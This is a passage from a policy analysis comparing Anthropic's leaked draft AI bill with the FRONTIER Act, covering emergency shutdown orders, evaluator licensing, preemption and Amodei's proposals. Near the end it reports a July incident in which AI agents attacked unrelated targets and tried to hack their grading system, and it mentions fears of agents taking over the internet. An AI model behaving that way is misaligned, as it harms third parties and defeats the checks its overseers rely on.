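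The fear of abuse is a much weaker reason to rule out standards for evaluators. A shutdown order can target one company without warning, whereas a general rule must also apply to that company's competitors, and the department has to propose it publicly first. An administration could still write a rule with one company in mind. For instance, it might require every framework to guarantee that the military could use a model without restrictions, on the ground that an unexpected shutdown could lead to deaths. But Anthropic would have advance notice of that rule, other developers might object as well, and a court could strike it down for having too little to do with catastrophic risk. A minimum standard for evaluators' technical skill would be even harder to abuse.

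A statute without rulemaking would not stop officials from setting standards either. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that the restrictions on Fable 5 were a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). If the department developed those standards informally, companies might have no right to comment on them, and there might be no statute limiting them.

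The treatment of states is the hardest part of the draft to explain as a defense against a hostile president. Someone who distrusted the federal executive could have left states free to license evaluators or raise standards, but Anthropic's draft reportedly withholds that power from both Commerce and the states. Mowshowitz's charge fits that combination better than Bullock's more charitable explanation does, although Cimino's promise to give states a role in evaluator standards would partly correct the problem.

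### Would the FRONTIER Act's safeguards be enough?

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had also seen an improvised shutdown, the Fable 5 action in June. Afterward, Trahan said that such decisions should follow rules "built to last beyond any one administration", as quoted in *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026). Several protections in Section 8 could help a company the government disliked.

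| Safeguard on emergency orders | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Commits the Secretary to facts and reasons that a judge can check | A provisional order needs only a preliminary basis |
| Expiry | Forces the Secretary to justify the order again | No limit on the number of renewals |
| Hearing | Shows the developer the information behind the order | The Secretary makes the decision |
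| Court review | A judge can overturn an unreasonable or unlawful final order | Comes late, and the judge gives the Secretary considerable leeway |
| Reports to Congress | Lawmakers get a copy within three days and a summary every six months | Congress may choose to do nothing |

Time limits on orders would probably help most. The Pentagon's designation had been in force for more than 200 days when the appeals court upheld it. To block a model for that long, the Secretary of Commerce would need a final order and at least one renewal, each with its own written finding. An official acting out of spite would find it harder to give a convincing reason each time.

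Reports to Congress would also be an improvement, because lawmakers would no longer have to write to Commerce to learn the legal basis of a shutdown, as they had to in June.

The right to advance notice is less reliable, because the Secretary can skip the notice in an emergency. The Pentagon relied on a similar justification. Morse describes the September ruling as upholding an immediate blacklisting "on urgent, national security grounds". If courts readily accept an official's claim of urgency, the companies that most need notice may not get it.

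The Act's provisions for court review leave a gap for retaliation claims. Before a final order, a developer can sue only over whether section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A company in Anthropic's position would instead claim that officials had used a valid power to punish it for its views. Anthropic won on that claim in San Francisco, but under section 8 a judge might not hear it for 45 days, or at all. The Supreme Court expects Congress to be very clear when it bars a constitutional claim from the courts, so a judge might find a way around this restriction. Congress could close the gap by adding retaliation to the claims that a developer can bring immediately.

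Even after a final order, any appeal would go to the same court that upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. If the full court reverses that ruling, the appeal will look like a stronger protection, but if the ruling stands, Anthropic's preference for a judge who owes the government no deference will be easier to defend.

None of these safeguards applies to the Under Secretary's rules or to decisions about IVO licenses. Only general administrative law would constrain those rules and decisions. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without a Senate vote, although the official who runs Commerce's export-control bureau needs Senate confirmation. Requiring confirmation for the Under Secretary too would give lawmakers some say over who writes the rules without weakening the rules.

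Neither bill would have prevented the Pentagon's designation, because the government did not base it on an imminent catastrophic risk and was not ordering Anthropic to suspend a model. Neither bill can do much about threats, because an official who hints at an emergency order hasn't issued one, so no written finding, hearing or submission to Congress is required. Anthropic's draft is somewhat better here, since a threat to ask a judge for an order is less frightening than a threat to issue one the same day.

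## How has Anthropic answered its critics, and where do the bills stand now?

Anthropic's answers have shifted since October. A spokesperson first defended the draft as company policy, but by early December Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was saying he had never read it. A week earlier, he had published a list of proposals that go well beyond the draft and, in several respects, beyond the FRONTIER Act.

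### What Anthropic asked for in June

In June, Anthropic asked for the government to have more power to block or deter dangerous releases than current law or the proposals then before Congress would give it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei thought even more aggressive regulation might be needed later. The critics in October were therefore judging Anthropic by roughly the standard it had set for itself.

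The framework contains a fairly detailed option for blocking models. A government agency would review the reports that developers and their evaluators produce, and could act if:

- the developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the model's safeguards in place.

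The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing more models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

This would have been much broader than the power in the draft. It would not have required the danger to be imminent, and a company that withheld information from its evaluator could have lost the right to release new models. Under the draft, withholding information might help the company, because Commerce would have less evidence to take to court.

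The draft's reliance on judges comes from Anthropic's June framework, in which the company suggested that the agency might have to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. But Anthropic also suggested that in an emergency a temporary restriction could take effect first and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. In the biological weapons case, that could have stopped the model on about day 4, as the FRONTIER Act would, and still brought the dispute before a judge. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism of the draft's blocking power by adding this emergency option to the bill.

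In its framework, Anthropic also anticipated Bullock's objection to unlicensed evaluators. It warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out "whichever evaluator(s) will ask the least of them". It suggested that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random when the stakes are high. Evaluators would then have less incentive to be lenient, because they could not win repeat business by pleasing a client. Anthropic also proposed that the industry pay evaluators through a common fund, and that governments explore licensing them. Under the draft bill, however, evaluators reportedly certify themselves and developers may pay them directly.

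Anthropic was less definite about rulemaking in June, when it said that an agency's rules could "potentially" play a broader role in keeping guidance current if the law guarded against excessive discretion. It also wanted any preemption to preserve state statutory and common-law claims outside the subjects that Congress expressly took over. That position is hard to reconcile with a draft that reportedly bars state courts from suspending a model.

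### A translation for a few offices

By 19 October, Anthony Cimino had described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices. In that statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he said the draft was incomplete partly because some ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were too new to put into policy language.

That explains why the draft has no rules on the pace of AI development, but not why it lacks standards for evaluators or has narrow grounds for blocking a model, since Anthropic had published broader proposals on both in June.

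Cimino's account also differs in tone from the company's first response. According to Bot Mutiny, the spokesperson who confirmed the draft to Politico called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." A lawmaker reading that would reasonably have taken the draft as a request for legislation.

Amodei himself first commented later in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety, including the draft bill and the company's $500 billion in deals for computing power. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the draft better. But he argued that Anthropic's costly decisions in favor of safety far outweighed Calvin's list, and cited its work on SB 53 and its strong safeguards against biological weapons.

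### Amodei's reply in December

Amodei gave a fuller explanation in a post of more than 2,200 words after Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticized the company again. Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about safety legislation, but that people should now judge them by their actions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) dates Amodei's post to Monday 7 December.

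A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), gives the most detail. Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that it was not even a first draft of a bill. He accepted responsibility for two mistakes by his team. It had made the text look complete, so readers could easily mistake it for a finished bill once it leaked, and it had written the preemption clause too broadly. He said he had not read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks talking to members of Congress, and probably published it.

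This makes Mowshowitz's charge about motive somewhat harder to sustain, at least against Amodei personally, because he did not choose the clauses of a bill he never read. It is a weaker defense of the company, because Anthropic's federal affairs staff gave the text to lawmakers, who had no way of knowing that Amodei hadn't approved it. The two mistakes also do not include the burden of proof on Commerce, which Cimino had at least discussed, or the unlicensed evaluators. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

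### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

Amodei had set out that position a week earlier in his second essay on pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) dates the essay to 30 November. It lists five elements that he thinks effective legislation needs at a minimum. The table compares them, and his view of state law, with the FRONTIER Act.

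| Element | Amodei's November essay | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally; serious incidents made public | Published when a model is released; confidential summaries of internal risks; incidents reported to the government |
| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or outsiders they license | Licensed IVOs for very large developers; unlicensed compliance auditors for large ones |
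| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every frontier company | IVOs can request documents, staff and systems, and report at least every six months |
| Limit on AI-driven research | Waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days | None |
| Pacing | Blocks on models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities | Emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risk only |
| State law | Mostly free to go further | No new duties on disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |

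Amodei's position on evaluators is now closer to the FRONTIER Act than to his own company's draft. He wants the government either to test models itself or to license the evaluators who do, which is the safeguard Bullock said the draft lacked.

Amodei has also changed his position on blocking models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as saying that the government should be able to stop the release, training or internal use of a model that presents "an unacceptable risk to the public." He wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions. That phrase normally describes a decision by an agency, although it doesn't rule out a role for a judge. "Unacceptable" is also a much lower bar than "imminent," the term in both bills. It could cover a company that planned to publish a dangerous model's weights in six months, a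 case that neither bill handles well.

Embedded evaluators would work inside a company continuously. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September essay (2026), compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished product. If managers decided in March to skip a safety test to meet a deadline, an embedded evaluator could hear about it that week, whereas an IVO might find it in a file in August, if the company had recorded it. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September without waiting for a law, and by the end of November it had begun working with such evaluators.

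The waiting period addresses the automation of AI research, which no specific duty in the FRONTIER Act covers. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to make later models more capable. If it finished the model on 1 March and the period was 60 days, its researchers would have to rely on older models until 30 April. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

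Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supports the idea but expects a modest effect. From his modeling, he estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and they assume the rule would apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving a model in many small steps. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, which Lifland thinks would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept to it throughout.

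Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how to pace AI development. He would limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research, because he doubts that anyone can yet reliably judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities. The FRONTIER Act's benchmark for IVOs has the same weakness.

Amodei writes that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" for state laws, and that states should be free to go further "in most areas", according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He also says that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, the draft's harshest critic, strongly agrees with him on both points. But "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption, and how much would depend on the text of a bill. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised draft.

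### How much should a safety bill ask for?

Part of the anger in October was about tactics. Hashim had expected a stronger bill after the summer's AI incidents and also feared that a weak federal law could prevent stronger rules later.

The best-known incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July. In his September essay, Amodei describes OpenAI's agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that was grading it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

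The incidents also increased concern in Congress. On 16 September, seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House, including both lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, asked House leaders for an urgent response. They called the incidents "warning shots" in their letter, which is quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

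Hashim's argument is strong, mainly because Anthropic was still offering its draft that month while Amodei was telling the public that the industry needed to slow down, but it needs some qualification. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced their bill in the week of the Hugging Face attack, so they knew about the attack but had little time to respond to it in the text. Also, the provisions on escaped models and automated research that Hashim praises in Anthropic's draft address the summer's failures more directly than a licensing rule would.

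Mowshowitz worries that the draft would act as an anchor, an opening offer that pulls the final deal toward it. A member of Congress who dislikes licensing could say that even Anthropic, the company best known for warning about AI, had not asked for it, which would make supporters' position seem extreme. This is plausible, but the FRONTIER Act was already public and had sponsors from both parties, so negotiators had a stronger starting point. Amodei has also publicly distanced himself from the draft, which should weaken its pull further.

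One argument for a more modest bill is the fate of California's SB 1047 in 2024. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols and be able to shut their models down. According to 凤凰网, Amodei recalls that every large AI company hated the bill, and that he thought a veto was almost certain unless at least one of them was neutral. He says he sketched several alternative versions, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and called Governor Gavin Newsom. The legislature adopted some of Anthropic's suggestions, but Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which required much less of companies.

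Supporters of a cautious strategy can argue that SB 1047 united the industry against regulation and that a narrower bill then succeeded. Opponents of that strategy can reply that weakening SB 1047 did not save it, and that Anthropic could have opened with its full June framework and accepted less later. The reply is more persuasive for a private discussion text, where asking for too much carries little risk. A company that starts with a compromise has less to concede later.

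Anthropic faces pressure from people who think it wants too much regulation. After the December post, one user asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing US law, and others accused Amodei of trying to suppress open-source competitors, whose models anyone can download. Terry's article describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. The November essay suggests that Amodei no longer thinks a modest opening offer would avoid this kind of reaction, if he ever did.

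### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has made little visible progress since July. On 9 September, LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its referral to two committees. There is no sign that either committee has voted on it since.

The current Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not enacted by then expires. Lawmakers could still attach parts of the FRONTIER Act to a larger bill that has to pass in December. Otherwise, a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce it with a new number, and the committees would start over. The sponsors could then fix problems such as the one-way compute threshold or the missing duty to follow an IVO's recommendations.

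Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will choose the committee chairs. That should help Trahan get a hearing, but it may also change the compromise behind the bill. She agreed to limit state laws when her party was in the minority, and House Democrats had opposed the broader preemption in the June draft. Democrats may now want less preemption, or more from developers in return for it. They will still need some Republican support, so Obernolte's backing remains valuable. Most bills require 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

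Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft, so it cannot expire in January. Any member of Congress could introduce all or part of it, with or without the company's approval. Amodei says he will personally lobby for AI legislation in Washington and the states in the coming months. His five elements are now a better guide than the October text to what he will ask for.

Other proposals, including those from ARI and OpenAI, may compete with both texts. On 23 July, the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* on a House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. That description would also fit the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, so it is unclear whether the "kill switch" bill is a separate bill and, if so, how much it differs.
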